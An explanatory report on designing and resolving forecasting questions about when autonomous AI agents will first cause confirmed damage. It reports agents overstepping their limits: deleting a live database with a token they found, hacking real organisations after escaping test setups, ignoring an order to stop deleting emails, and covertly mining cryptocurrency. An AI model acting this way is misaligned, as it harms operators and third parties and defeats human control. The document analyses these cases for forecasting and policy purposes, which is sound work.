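# Forecasting when autonomous AI agents will first cause confirmed real-world damage

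## What is being forecast, and how forecasting questions work

Since at least 2023, forecasters have tried to estimate when an AI system acting on its own will first do damage that outsiders can confirm. An early example is *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), a question on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions from the public. Auto-GPT, a free program released that spring, let a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) split a goal into tasks and work through them without a person prompting each one. Forty-three forecasters predicted when such a system would be "first reported to have been used to do significant real-world harm", and their median was 5 May 2024. The answer is still arguable because the title doesn't specify how much harm counts as "significant", and because "used" covers deliberate attacks by criminals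 as well as accidents. By the end of 2026, agents had deleted company data and broken into company systems, but a strict reader could still call the damage too small or attribute it to a person.

### Agents, autonomous harm and misuse

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through tools or software to reach a goal, without approval of each step. Usually, a person gives the model a goal and the model works toward it in a loop. It writes out an action, such as a command to run or an email to send, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model then picks the next action, and this continues until it reaches the goal or something stops it. By this definition, a model is an agent if it has standing permission to run its own commands, but not if it only drafts them for a person to check and run. How much damage an agent can do depends a good deal on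 what it has permission to do.

Autonomous harm is harm from an act that the agent chose and no person directed. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent (the product Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a task it had been given in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It had a problem with its credentials and found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file. Without being asked to, it used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

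Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause. In October 2026, a cybersecurity researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use AI agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The agents may well have chosen many of the individual steps, but this is still misuse because the hacker intended the break-ins.

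Forecasters also need to distinguish damage caused by agents from ordinary software failure, because software faults have caused losses for decades and a question that counted them would have been resolved long before AI agents existed. A backup script with a mistyped folder name can destroy a database as thoroughly as the PocketOS agent did, but it will make the same mistake every time it runs, and an engineer can point to the faulty line. The model generated the PocketOS deletion in response to what it found that day, and no line of code specified it.

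Some people don't accept that an agent can be responsible for harm. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors, and Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. They seem right about blame. At PocketOS, for example, the agent could read a file containing a token with the power to delete live data. But whether a person directed the act is a question of fact, and a company can be fully liable for an act that no person directed. The law is also unsettled. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) calls responsibility for such attacks an untested question, and Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, finds no clear answer in existing law. A forecasting question that depended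 on a court assigning blame could stay open for years.

### From opening to resolution

A forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the answer is Yes, No or a particular date. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand the criteria differently, they are forecasting different events, and one of them may get a bad score despite forecasting well the event they had in mind.

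Any logged-in Metaculus user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the best ones. Users can forecast from the open date until the closing date. The person who submits the question sets the closing date and a resolution date, when they expect the question to resolve. The Auto-GPT question opened on 14 May 2023, closed on 10 June 2023 and was scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2027. Forecasters therefore had four weeks to predict events over the next three and a half years, and their forecast could not reflect anything agents did after June 2023.

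The resolver is the person, panel or platform that applies the criteria. On Metaculus this is normally an administrator, and the platform rejects questions that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes of work, unless it judges the question important enough. Tracing a cyberattack to its cause takes longer than that, so questions about agents rely on a resolution source, a publication or body whose statement determines the answer. This is probably why so many of their titles include the word "reported".

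Some questions never get an answer. Metaculus marks a question Ambiguous when the facts stay unclear, for instance because news reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, or when an assumption behind the question turns out to be false. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Manifold, a prediction market, has looser rules. Whoever created a market resolves it and may use their own judgement. Moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances, and only moderators or staff can cancel a market and return the stakes.

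### Deadlines and dates

A question writer can ask whether an event will happen by a deadline, or when it will happen. In November 2025, Metaculus had one question of each kind on nearly the same subject. Forecasters gave a 95% probability that, before 2033, an AI system would be reported to have independently gained unauthorised access to another computer system. Their median date for an AI gaining unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment was 6 June 2029.

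For a yes/no question the forecaster gives a single number, which Metaculus restricts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. For a date question the forecaster spreads probability over the calendar by shaping one or more bell curves. If $T$ is the date of the event, the result is a function

$$F(t) = P(T \le t)$$

which gives the probability that the event happens by date $t$. The median is the date at which $F$ reaches 50%. A date forecast therefore contains an answer to every yes/no question about the same event, and a median of 6 June 2029 amounts to saying 50% to "by 6 June 2029?". The calendar can also be open at the far end. On the Auto-GPT question it ran to 30 December 2026, and forecasters could leave some probability for any later date.

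The two figures from November 2025, 50% by mid-2029 and 95% by the end of 2032, don't quite belong on a single curve $F$, because one title requires a report and an AI that acted "independently", while the other mentions neither.

By default, Metaculus uses the day on which events met the question's criteria, even if conclusive evidence arrives later. When the event is itself a report, as with Auto-GPT, the date of the report counts, and the harm may have happened months earlier.

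Metaculus can also make one question conditional on another. Its question *When will agentized-LLMs first cause harm?* (2023) collected two sets of dates, one assuming that an LLM agent would improve itself by 1 July 2023 and one assuming that none would. Metaculus annuls the set whose assumption turns out to be false.

### Community predictions, market prices and the main venues

Metaculus combines individual forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In Metaculus's example, two forecasters say 80% and 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. It drops to 60% when a third forecaster joins at 20%, then to 50% when the forecaster at 60% withdraws. The advantage of a median is that one extreme forecast can't move it very far. If the third forecaster had said 1% instead of 20%, the median of the three would still have been 60%.

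On Manifold, the probability comes from a market price instead. Traders buy shares that pay 1 unit if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No, so a price of 0.50 corresponds to a probability of 50%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 60% expects to make 0.10 on each share at that price, and their buying pushes the price up. Traders who stake the most have the most influence, so one large bet can move the probability a long way in a market with little money in it. For a market on an obscure agent incident, it is worth checking the number of traders before relying on the percentage.

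Five forecasting venues matter for this subject. Metaculus asks users for probabilities and involves no betting. Manifold users bet with play money called mana, and anyone can create a market. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting programme of the US research organisation RAND, has closed, but RAND keeps a read-only archive of it covering 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions. Good Judgment Open is the public site of a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, an academic team in a forecasting programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which since June 2025 has surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 forecasters with outstanding records and about 1,400 members of the public.

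### Scoring a forecast

The commonest measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that an agent will cause a loss of $10 million by some deadline. If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

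The squaring makes honesty the best policy. A forecaster who really believes 80%, and says so, can expect 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average. Claiming 100% instead gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. (The simpler rule of awarding points equal to the probability on the right answer lacks it, and rewards exaggeration.)

RAND's archive ranks forecasters by a relative version of the Brier score. Metaculus bases its scores on a different proper rule, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a score of −4.6 for a forecaster who was wrong at 99% and −6.9 for one who was wrong at 99.9%. Metaculus also publishes a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. That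 average covers every subject on the site, from unemployment to rockets, so it would be a weak guide to first-of-a-kind events involving agents.

Questions about a first event can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs, depending on how they are scored. "Will an agent cause a death before 2030?" can resolve early only as Yes, because a No has to wait for the deadline. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over time. If that average stopped at the day of resolution, an early Yes would put all the weight on forecasts from the first few months, so forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later, whatever they believed. To prevent this, Metaculus scores the days between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero and includes them in the average.

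### Who uses these forecasts

Governments are the users that forecasting programmes have sought most openly. RAND's *About INFER* describes the forerunner of the RAND initiative and lists its uses as early warning of threats, assessment of risks to government programmes, and decisions about where to put resources. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would have the US Director of National Intelligence's office resume its work on crowd forecasting. In both this proposal and *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), forecasts supplement analysts' existing methods. All three documents are aimed at security and intelligence officials. A regulator could use the same forecasts to decide how urgently to write rules for agents, but that is more a possible use than an established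 one.

Insurers have a more direct interest, since the price of a policy depends on how often losses occur and how large they are. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the companies reviewing their cyber policies. They have to decide, among other things, whether an autonomous system fits the traditional definition of an attacker. The insurance broker Aon forecasts that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027. That figure would include misuse, so it cannot substitute for a forecast of autonomous harm.

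AI laboratories face this question whenever they decide how tightly to contain an agent, or whether to continue at all. OpenAI paused training of its models after its agents interacted with US government websites, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The chance of another incident affects how long such a pause should last. In public forecasting, though, the laboratories are more visible as contributors than as users of the forecasts. LEAP's experts, for example, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

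### The position in December 2026

Unauthorised access by AI agents is now confirmed. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed attacks by their own agents. Agents have also destroyed data, as in the PocketOS case. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved, although Cyera sells security software for agents and has an interest in a high count. A forecasting question about unauthorised access could resolve Yes even if no agent had, by its own choice, caused a $10 million loss or a death. Reuters wrote on 27 August that the attacks disclosed by the three developers had caused no reported damage. A month later, *Media Monitor* reported that many experts thought a more damaging incident was only a matter of time.

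## Deciding what counts as an agent, as damage and as first

Whether an AI agent has already caused its first autonomous harm depends mostly on the definition. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes three events from a few weeks in March. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted emails in bulk while its user, an AI safety director at Meta, told it to stop. A Chinese agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. None of these comes close to a damage threshold of $1 billion. Anyone writing a forecasting question therefore has to choose which systems count, how much human direction to allow, how much damage is enough, and what makes an event the first.

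### Which systems count

The broadest definition of an agent includes any machine learning system. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) put about 30 questions to readers and used "AI" loosely, to mean machine learning or computers that try to do human tasks. An "AI system" in these questions may take any action as long as it receives no human input. Language models count, with or without tools, and so do self-driving cars. A definition this broad is a problem for a question about a first event, because the first death involving machine learning has already happened. People had died in cars running driver-assistance software years before anyone built an agent on a language model.

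Some forecasting questions count only damage caused by advanced models. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires a "sufficiently advanced AI model", which excludes ordinary software bugs and simple systems that read printed text or recognise speech. An aircraft piloted by AI would qualify, even though its software might be good only at flying. Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* requires a model close to the state of the art. In April 2023 its creator listed GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and possibly Bard. GPT-3.5 would no longer qualify, so an agent running on an old model could ruin a company without counting.

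*SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes a California bill that defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This definition is precise, but it does not account for the permissions an agent will have.

Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* has the most useful definition of an agent for this subject: an LLM or similar model set up so that it can execute commands or code. This definition excludes driver assistance and doesn't require anyone to judge how advanced the model is. It also excludes some serious harms. The $1 billion market lists a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves as a qualifying event, but a chatbot that only talks isn't an agent under Manifold's definition because it can't execute commands or code.

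### How much human direction to allow

The phrase "used to do" in Metaculus' Auto-GPT question covered misuse as well as accidents. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), which resolved No, was broader still. An attack before 2025 only had to use LLMs "in some important way", so one planned and launched entirely by a person could have counted.

Potts (2025), in *Propel AI hands-on session*, tried to exclude misuse by specifying that the AI's actions would be "not the result of deliberate guidance by humans". Small groups at the session in April 2025 scored the claim that an autonomous AI would cause harm of this kind, costing over $1 billion, before 2030. But every agent gets some guidance. Suppose a manager tells an agent to cut the company's cloud bill, and it deletes a live database to save on storage. The manager guided the agent deliberately,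 but not towards deleting the database. Potts also let the groups revise the wording, which suits a discussion but means that their scores may refer to different events.

Carlini's test, copied in Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, is whether the AI was the "primary cause", with legal or moral fault as a guide. A bridge collapse counts if an AI system designed the bridge and nobody reviewed the design, but if an engineer reviewed it and signed it off, the engineer is at fault. Legal fault is a poor guide because it falls on people and companies even when nobody directed the act, so applying it literally could exclude nearly every case.

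The "rogue AI" market depends on where the harmful behaviour came from. It covers any major AI "not trained to cause harm" that causes or attempts significant harm. The creator excludes the case of a student who trains an AI to break out of toy sandboxes (isolated test environments), only for it to break out of a real one. The market was meant to capture harmful goals that arise spontaneously, not AIs that are merely more capable than intended. This exclusion matters more now than it did in 2023. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which evaluators told models to break into fictional targets and the models broke into real organisations.

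Forecasting questions also differ on whether damage counts when human neglect contributed to it. On the $1 billion market, a trader asked about an accident in which people failed to check on an AI although their contract required it. The market's creator called this "a clear YES". *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasting questions, describes two Metaculus questions about "AI malfunction" that exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI.

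The table applies five of these wordings to three situations. Where the text doesn't settle the matter, the entry is a judgement based on its examples and the creators' comments.

| Situation | Potts | Carlini | Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | Manifold, major company | Metaculus, AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person orders a disaster and the AI plans it | No | Probably no | Yes | No | No |
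| An agent makes a harmful mistake while staff neglect to check it | Yes | Probably yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A person reviews and approves an AI's faulty code | Unclear | No | Probably no | No | Unclear |

The surprising "Yes" in the top row means that the $1 billion market includes some misuse. Its creator would count a disaster that a person ordered, provided the AI worked out the details. If terrorists used ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb, that would not count, but a new type of bomb with a much bigger explosion would.

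A better test compares the instruction with the harmful act. Manifold's question *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* allows broad instructions such as "improve our security" but excludes direct ones such as "steal these secrets". This test closely fits the idea of autonomous harm, and investigators can often apply it because the instruction is usually a written prompt. Cases between these two kinds of instruction, including the Anthropic evaluations, are still hard to classify.

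### What counts as damage

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions that many later documents build on. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be any of the following:

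- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses are hazards. If an agent tries to delete a database and a safeguard stops it, the OECD would call that a hazard, while the "rogue AI" market could resolve Yes because its criteria include attempts.

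The boundary between incidents and hazards is less firm in practice. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into the two categories, and each event takes the label that most of its articles receive. An incident covered by three articles is therefore labelled a hazard if two of them look like reports of a hazard.

These definitions are too broad to settle a forecasting question by themselves, because they include misuse and set no minimum loss. The OECD's definition of a serious incident includes any death, but for property it requires only "serious harm", which each jurisdiction may interpret differently. A question writer has to set a minimum amount of damage and decide which losses count toward it.

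Lost data is hard to price, because a deleted database may be worth nothing to anyone but its owner, who may have a backup. One example in the major-company market is an agent that "irrecoverably" deletes an important database, but someone would still have to show that the loss met the market's damage threshold. The best available measure is probably the cost of restoring or recreating the data, plus the business lost in the meantime. Leaks need separate treatment, because the owner still has the data and much of the harm may fall on the people it describes.

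The total cost of an outage is also hard to calculate. One case mentioned in the $1 billion market is an AI-led cyberattack that takes down a service as widely used as Gmail. The provider can estimate its own lost revenue, but most of the cost would fall on users, and some of their work would be delayed rather than lost. The total would depend heavily on whose losses the estimate included.

Clean-up costs should count as damage, although none of the damage questions discussed here mentions them by name. After a break-in, the victim has to pay investigators, replace credentials and rebuild servers, and these may be the only losses documented by invoices. One drawback of counting them is that a cautious company might spend more on a trivial intrusion than a careless company spends on a serious one.

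Reputational harm is harder to justify including in a dollar total, because Perset and Aranda list it among the kinds of harm that are hard to quantify. The OECD still counts reputational harm to an organisation as harm to property, and reputational harm to an individual as a possible breach of rights, so the published attack in Krueger's list might be an AI incident.

Share-price falls are easy to measure, but counting them as damage can change the answer. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* sets a threshold of $100 million, and its background notes mention one false chatbot answer that erased $100 billion of shareholder value within hours. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster* asked whether the fall of about $1 trillion in technology shares after the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular would count. The AI hadn't malfunctioned in that case. Prices can also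 recover quickly, as they did after an old story about a United Airlines bankruptcy resurfaced in 2008 and after a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, two of the examples Potts gave the groups.

The $1 billion market excludes temporary crashes and falls in market value caused by embarrassment, and SB 53 excludes any loss in the value of equity. The major-company market instead requires a company worth over $10 billion before the incident to suffer at least one of three outcomes: damage of clear monetary value over $1 billion, bankruptcy, or a fall of at least 50% in market value, measured from the year's previous low. The agent must clearly be the main cause. A fall that large is rare enough to be meaningful, but the criteria set no minimum duration.

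Counting deaths and financial damage together requires a dollar value for each death. The $1 billion market uses $10 million, so 60 deaths and $400 million of other damage would be enough. Other sources imply very different values. Carlini's unit is a thousand deaths or a billion dollars, which implies $1 million per death. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on its 2026 expert survey, uses 50 deaths or $100 billion, which implies $2 billion per death. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 million deaths and $100 billion as examples of catastrophic harm, which implies $100,000 per death. I doubt anyone meant to value lives so differently, but the ratio affects which kind of event will settle the question. At 50 deaths or $100 billion, a single airliner crash would be enough, while a cyberattack that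 killed no one would have to be among the most expensive disasters in history.

The question writer also has to decide whether to add events together. The $1 billion market requires a single event. Carlini's question adds up everything within three days, including unrelated crashes of self-driving cars. A trader on another Manifold market asked whether 100 deaths from an AI medical assistant's errors, spread over months or years, would be enough, or whether the AI would have to blow up a building. A single-event rule is better for a question about the first event, because a running total has no obvious date.

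### First to occur, first reported or first confirmed

Incidents can come to light in a different order from the one in which they happened. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, the month it took place. That disclosure led Anthropic to review its own evaluations, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic later found a fourth that its initial search had missed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* dates it to January. A forecaster asked when any of these models first gained unauthorised access would have said July, then April, then January, as the evidence came in.

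People usually want to know which case was the first to occur, but nobody can be sure that an earlier one won't turn up. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed the intrusions. The date of the first reported case won't change, but it depends on who is looking and who is willing to publish, and a false report can count as the first. One prediction for 2025, quoted on Manifold, included the claim that no AI safety incident had ever occurred in the real world, with a note in brackets that at least none had been "publicly reported". Only the claim in brackets could be checked.

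For an incident to count as "first confirmed", someone other than the original source must establish the facts, not just repeat them. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* also gives April as the earliest date but attributes it to Anthropic, so a resolver who treated the article as independent confirmation would count the same evidence twice.

Some questions combine these meanings. For the major-company market, the incident must occur in 2026 and traders must submit the evidence before the market closes. The loss-of-control market also requires public documentation by 31 December 2026. An incident like Anthropic's in January would have been disclosed in time to count if it had caused enough damage. If the same event had happened in November, the questions would probably have resolved No, even if everyone later agreed that it was real. Question writers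 can avoid some of this problem by asking for the date of the earliest event documented by a fixed deadline, and recording the disclosure date separately.

### A ladder of thresholds

Several thresholds, from small to large, are more useful to a forecaster than a single one, which gives little information until something crosses it. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* covers the lowest threshold here. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* sets one near the top, at least 1 million deaths.

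| Rung | What has to happen | Where a similar threshold appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorised access to another computer system | Manifold, unauthorised access |
| 2 | Actual harm of any size, such as deleted data | Perset and Aranda, AI incident |
| 3 | $10 million of damage or one death | Perset and Aranda, serious AI incident (for the death) |
| 4 | $100 million of damage or 10 deaths | Manifold, loss of control (dollars only) |
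| 5 | $1 billion of damage or 100 deaths | Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives |
| 6 | $200 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths | Metaculus, AI malfunction |
| 7 | 1 million deaths | Manifold, rogue AI |
| 8 | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity | Forecasting Research Institute |

Suppose that the definitions, deadline and standard of proof are the same on every rung. An event that kills 1,000 people has then also killed 100. If $H$ is the higher rung and $L$ is a lower one that it implies,

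$$P(L) = P(H) + P(L \text{ but not } H)$$

The last term can't be negative, so $P(H)$ can't exceed $P(L)$. The difference between them is the chance of reaching the lower rung without reaching the higher one. For the Metaculus pair, *Probability of AI-caused disaster* subtracts 25% from 80%, which leaves a 55% chance of a disaster between the two sizes. The probability of reaching the higher rung by any given day also can't exceed that of reaching the lower one, so the higher rung's median date can't be earlier.

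Real forecasts sometimes break this rule. The same post describes a Manifold market at 56% on an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people, and another at 55% on one killing at least 1,000. A trader could buy Yes on 1,000 deaths for 0.55 and No on 10,000 deaths for 0.44, a total of 0.99. At least one share must pay 1, and both pay if the death toll falls between the thresholds. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, which is probably why nobody had corrected the prices.

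Other forecasts seem to contradict each other only because their questions are worded differently. The post also describes a market on 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage that had a higher probability than one on 100,000 deaths, but the first market also counted misuse and purely economic damage and had a later deadline. Sixty deaths would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, but not Manifold's threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion unless there was also $1 billion of damage. The 1-million-death market adds up incidents from different systems over 365 days, so thousands of small accidents could satisfy it even if none killed 100 people.

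Rung 1, unauthorised access, needs particular care because an agent can cause damage without it. An agent with valid credentials can delete a database or send a ruinous payment using only the access it was authorised to have. A $1 billion loss could therefore come before the first unauthorised access, though this is unlikely, and a forecaster could give the loss the higher probability without contradiction.

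The simplest way to keep a ladder consistent is to write one question and change only the number. Metaculus' December 2024 draft *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously* does this for 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million deaths before 2050. The design works well for catastrophic risk, but its lowest threshold is too high to be of much use for forecasting what agents will do in the next few years.

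### Precision and what people care about

Carlini argues that predictions should be precise because vague ones can't be refuted. Someone who says "AIs can never reason" can always redefine reasoning, whereas a prediction that no AI will beat a human at Go can be proven false. Predictions that agents will soon do "serious harm" are also too vague to refute.

But a question writer can also make the criteria so strict that they miss the event. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* excludes incidents caused by operator or user error and requires a direct link to an AI system or its misuse. One commenter objected to the phrase "directly and unambiguously" because nothing would ever resolve Yes, and this would "say more about the resolver than the question". The objection is partly right, since most accidents have several causes, and with agents a person has nearly always given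 too much access or failed to check something. The major-company market has clearer criteria, but they would exclude an agent that bankrupted a company worth $9 billion.

Numerical thresholds are also more arbitrary than they look. According to National Law Review, New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, originally defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment replaced that term with "catastrophic risk" and lowered the threshold to more than 50 people, as in California's law. A forecaster using the statutory threshold would have had to change the forecast because the law changed, even with no new evidence about AI.

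For forecasts over the next few years, the thresholds from $10 million to $1 billion seem the most informative. They are high enough to matter to insurers and regulators, and low enough that a forecast made now might be scored before agents become very different from today's. Unauthorised access is also worth tracking because it can matter even when the victim loses nothing. The access question on Manifold describes it as a sign of independent action that an AI's creators might not have predicted.

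## Writing resolution criteria: sources, standard of proof and deadlines

After choosing a damage threshold, such as $10 million, a question writer must also decide which sources can settle the question, how sure the resolver must be, and how late the evidence can arrive. These choices can change the answer as much as the threshold does.

### One question, clause by clause

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a useful example because it tried to settle nearly everything in advance. It asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and the question resolved No. It concerns misuse by a state, but a question about autonomous harm needs most of the same clauses.

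| Clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Only 19 named countries count | An argument that Poland or Kenya qualifies because the EU and the African Union belong to the G20 |
| AI must play a substantial part in the attack, and a credible report calling it "AI-enabled" or similar is enough | A technical dispute about the AI's contribution that no resolver could investigate |
| A G20 government, an established security or technology company, or a national cyber agency must attribute the attack to a state | A Yes based on the victim's suspicions |
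| A hacking group on a recognised list of state-linked groups qualifies even if nobody confirms the state's role | A No on a technicality |
| The disruption must be measurable, for example an outage of two hours or a loss above $1 million | A dispute about the word "significant" |
| The attacker need not have intended to hit that target | An argument that damage spreading from another victim doesn't count |
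| Spying without disruption doesn't count | A Yes from campaigns like that of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that compromised at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024 |
| Blocked attacks and purely precautionary shutdowns don't count | A Yes based on what might have happened |

The clause on AI makes the question easy to resolve, but it leaves the decision to whoever describes the attack. AI-written phishing emails could be enough to satisfy it, and security companies have a commercial reason to call an attack "AI-powered". Two other clauses conflict. A "forced shutdown" counts as disruption, but a solely defensive shutdown does not. If hackers got into a pipeline operator's billing computers and the operator stopped the pipeline because it couldn't tell how far they had gone, a resolver could defend either answer.

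The question also joins three conditions with "and": AI involvement, attribution to a state, and disruption. Some attack or other was almost certain to meet each condition, but a single attack had to meet all three. For any one attack,

$$P(D \text{ and } S \text{ and } A) = P(D) \times P(S \mid D) \times P(A \mid D, S)$$

where $D$ is disruption, $S$ is attribution to a state and $A$ is a credible description of the attack as AI-enabled. The vertical bar means "given". Conditional probabilities are necessary because the conditions aren't independent. State hackers may, for instance, use AI more than others do.

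In an example with invented numbers, ten attacks disrupt G20 infrastructure during the period, one in five gets a qualifying attribution, and credible reports describe one in ten of the attributed attacks as AI-enabled. Each disruptive attack then has a 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% chance of meeting all the conditions, and the chance that at least one of the ten meets them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If only half of the attributions arrive before the deadline, the chance falls to about 10%, and a forecaster who had read a lot about state hackers, AI and power cuts could easily have guessed much higher.

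### How much proof is enough

The lowest standard of proof in common use is a credible media report. A resolver can check it in minutes, but a reputable newspaper may only be repeating one company's account.

An alternative that sounds stricter is to require that the harm be "widely attributed" to an AI agent. This protects against a single careless article. But the number of sources needed is undefined, and twenty outlets may all rely on the same blog post. The requirement also favours the first explanation people hear, which is often incomplete in a cyberattack.

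Preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in civil courts, means that a claim is more likely true than not. To apply it, the resolver has to weigh the evidence instead of counting articles. Manifold's question on AI access to restricted systems uses the "balance of evidence" for borderline cases, but under its criteria the resolver should also tend not to count ambiguous or thinly documented incidents. An incident that is 55% likely to qualify would pass on the balance of evidence but might still be rejected as ambiguous.

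When a question has several conditions, the criteria should apply this standard to the whole claim, not to each condition separately. Suppose a resolver is 70% sure that an agent was responsible, 70% sure that nobody directed it and 70% sure that the loss was large enough. Each condition meets the standard on its own, but if they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.7³, or about 34%, which is too low.

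An official finding is the strictest of these standards. The same Manifold question comes close to it, because it accepts only a report from a government or international body, or major news coverage of such a body's findings. In US aviation, a question writer could rely on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists this lack of power among the reasons companies cooperate with the board. No comparable body routinely investigates incidents involving AI agents, so a question that required an official finding could resolve No just because no agency had investigated.

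Lenient standards of proof are especially risky for questions about a first event, because one wrongly accepted claim resolves the question permanently. If 20 doubtful claims come up in a year and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

RAND's question sets different standards of proof for different facts, which works fairly well. A journalist's description is enough to establish the AI's role, but blaming a state requires "a formal assessment with reasonable confidence". A question about autonomous harm should set its strictest standard for showing that no person directed the act.

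### Company disclosures, courts and databases

Most of what the public knows about agents breaking into real systems comes from company disclosures. The developer or operator usually holds the logs. Its admission that its own agent did the harm is believable because it is against the company's interest, but its claim that the damage was small deserves less trust. Victims seeking compensation have an incentive to overstate the damage. A figure in a securities filing is better than one in a press release, because a false statement in a filing can bring penalties.

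Courts can compel companies to hand over logs, and each side can test the other's evidence. But judgments can take years, many cases settle without any finding, and a complaint is only an allegation. For a question about a single year, the useful court documents will probably be sworn statements and exhibits, which can become public long before a judgment.

Incident databases are better for finding candidate incidents than for confirming them. The AI Incident Database and similar projects curate public submissions. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the AI Incident Database's definition includes alleged harms, so an entry may show only that somebody made an allegation. Wei and Heim note that these projects lack support from industry and government. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and few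 of them would have access to a company's logs.

### Mandatory reports in California and the EU

Laws that force companies to report incidents seem likely to help, but in November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had such laws specifically for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the term covers four kinds of event:

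- harm from a catastrophic risk
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if death, injury or property damage follows
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in order to get round the developer's controls

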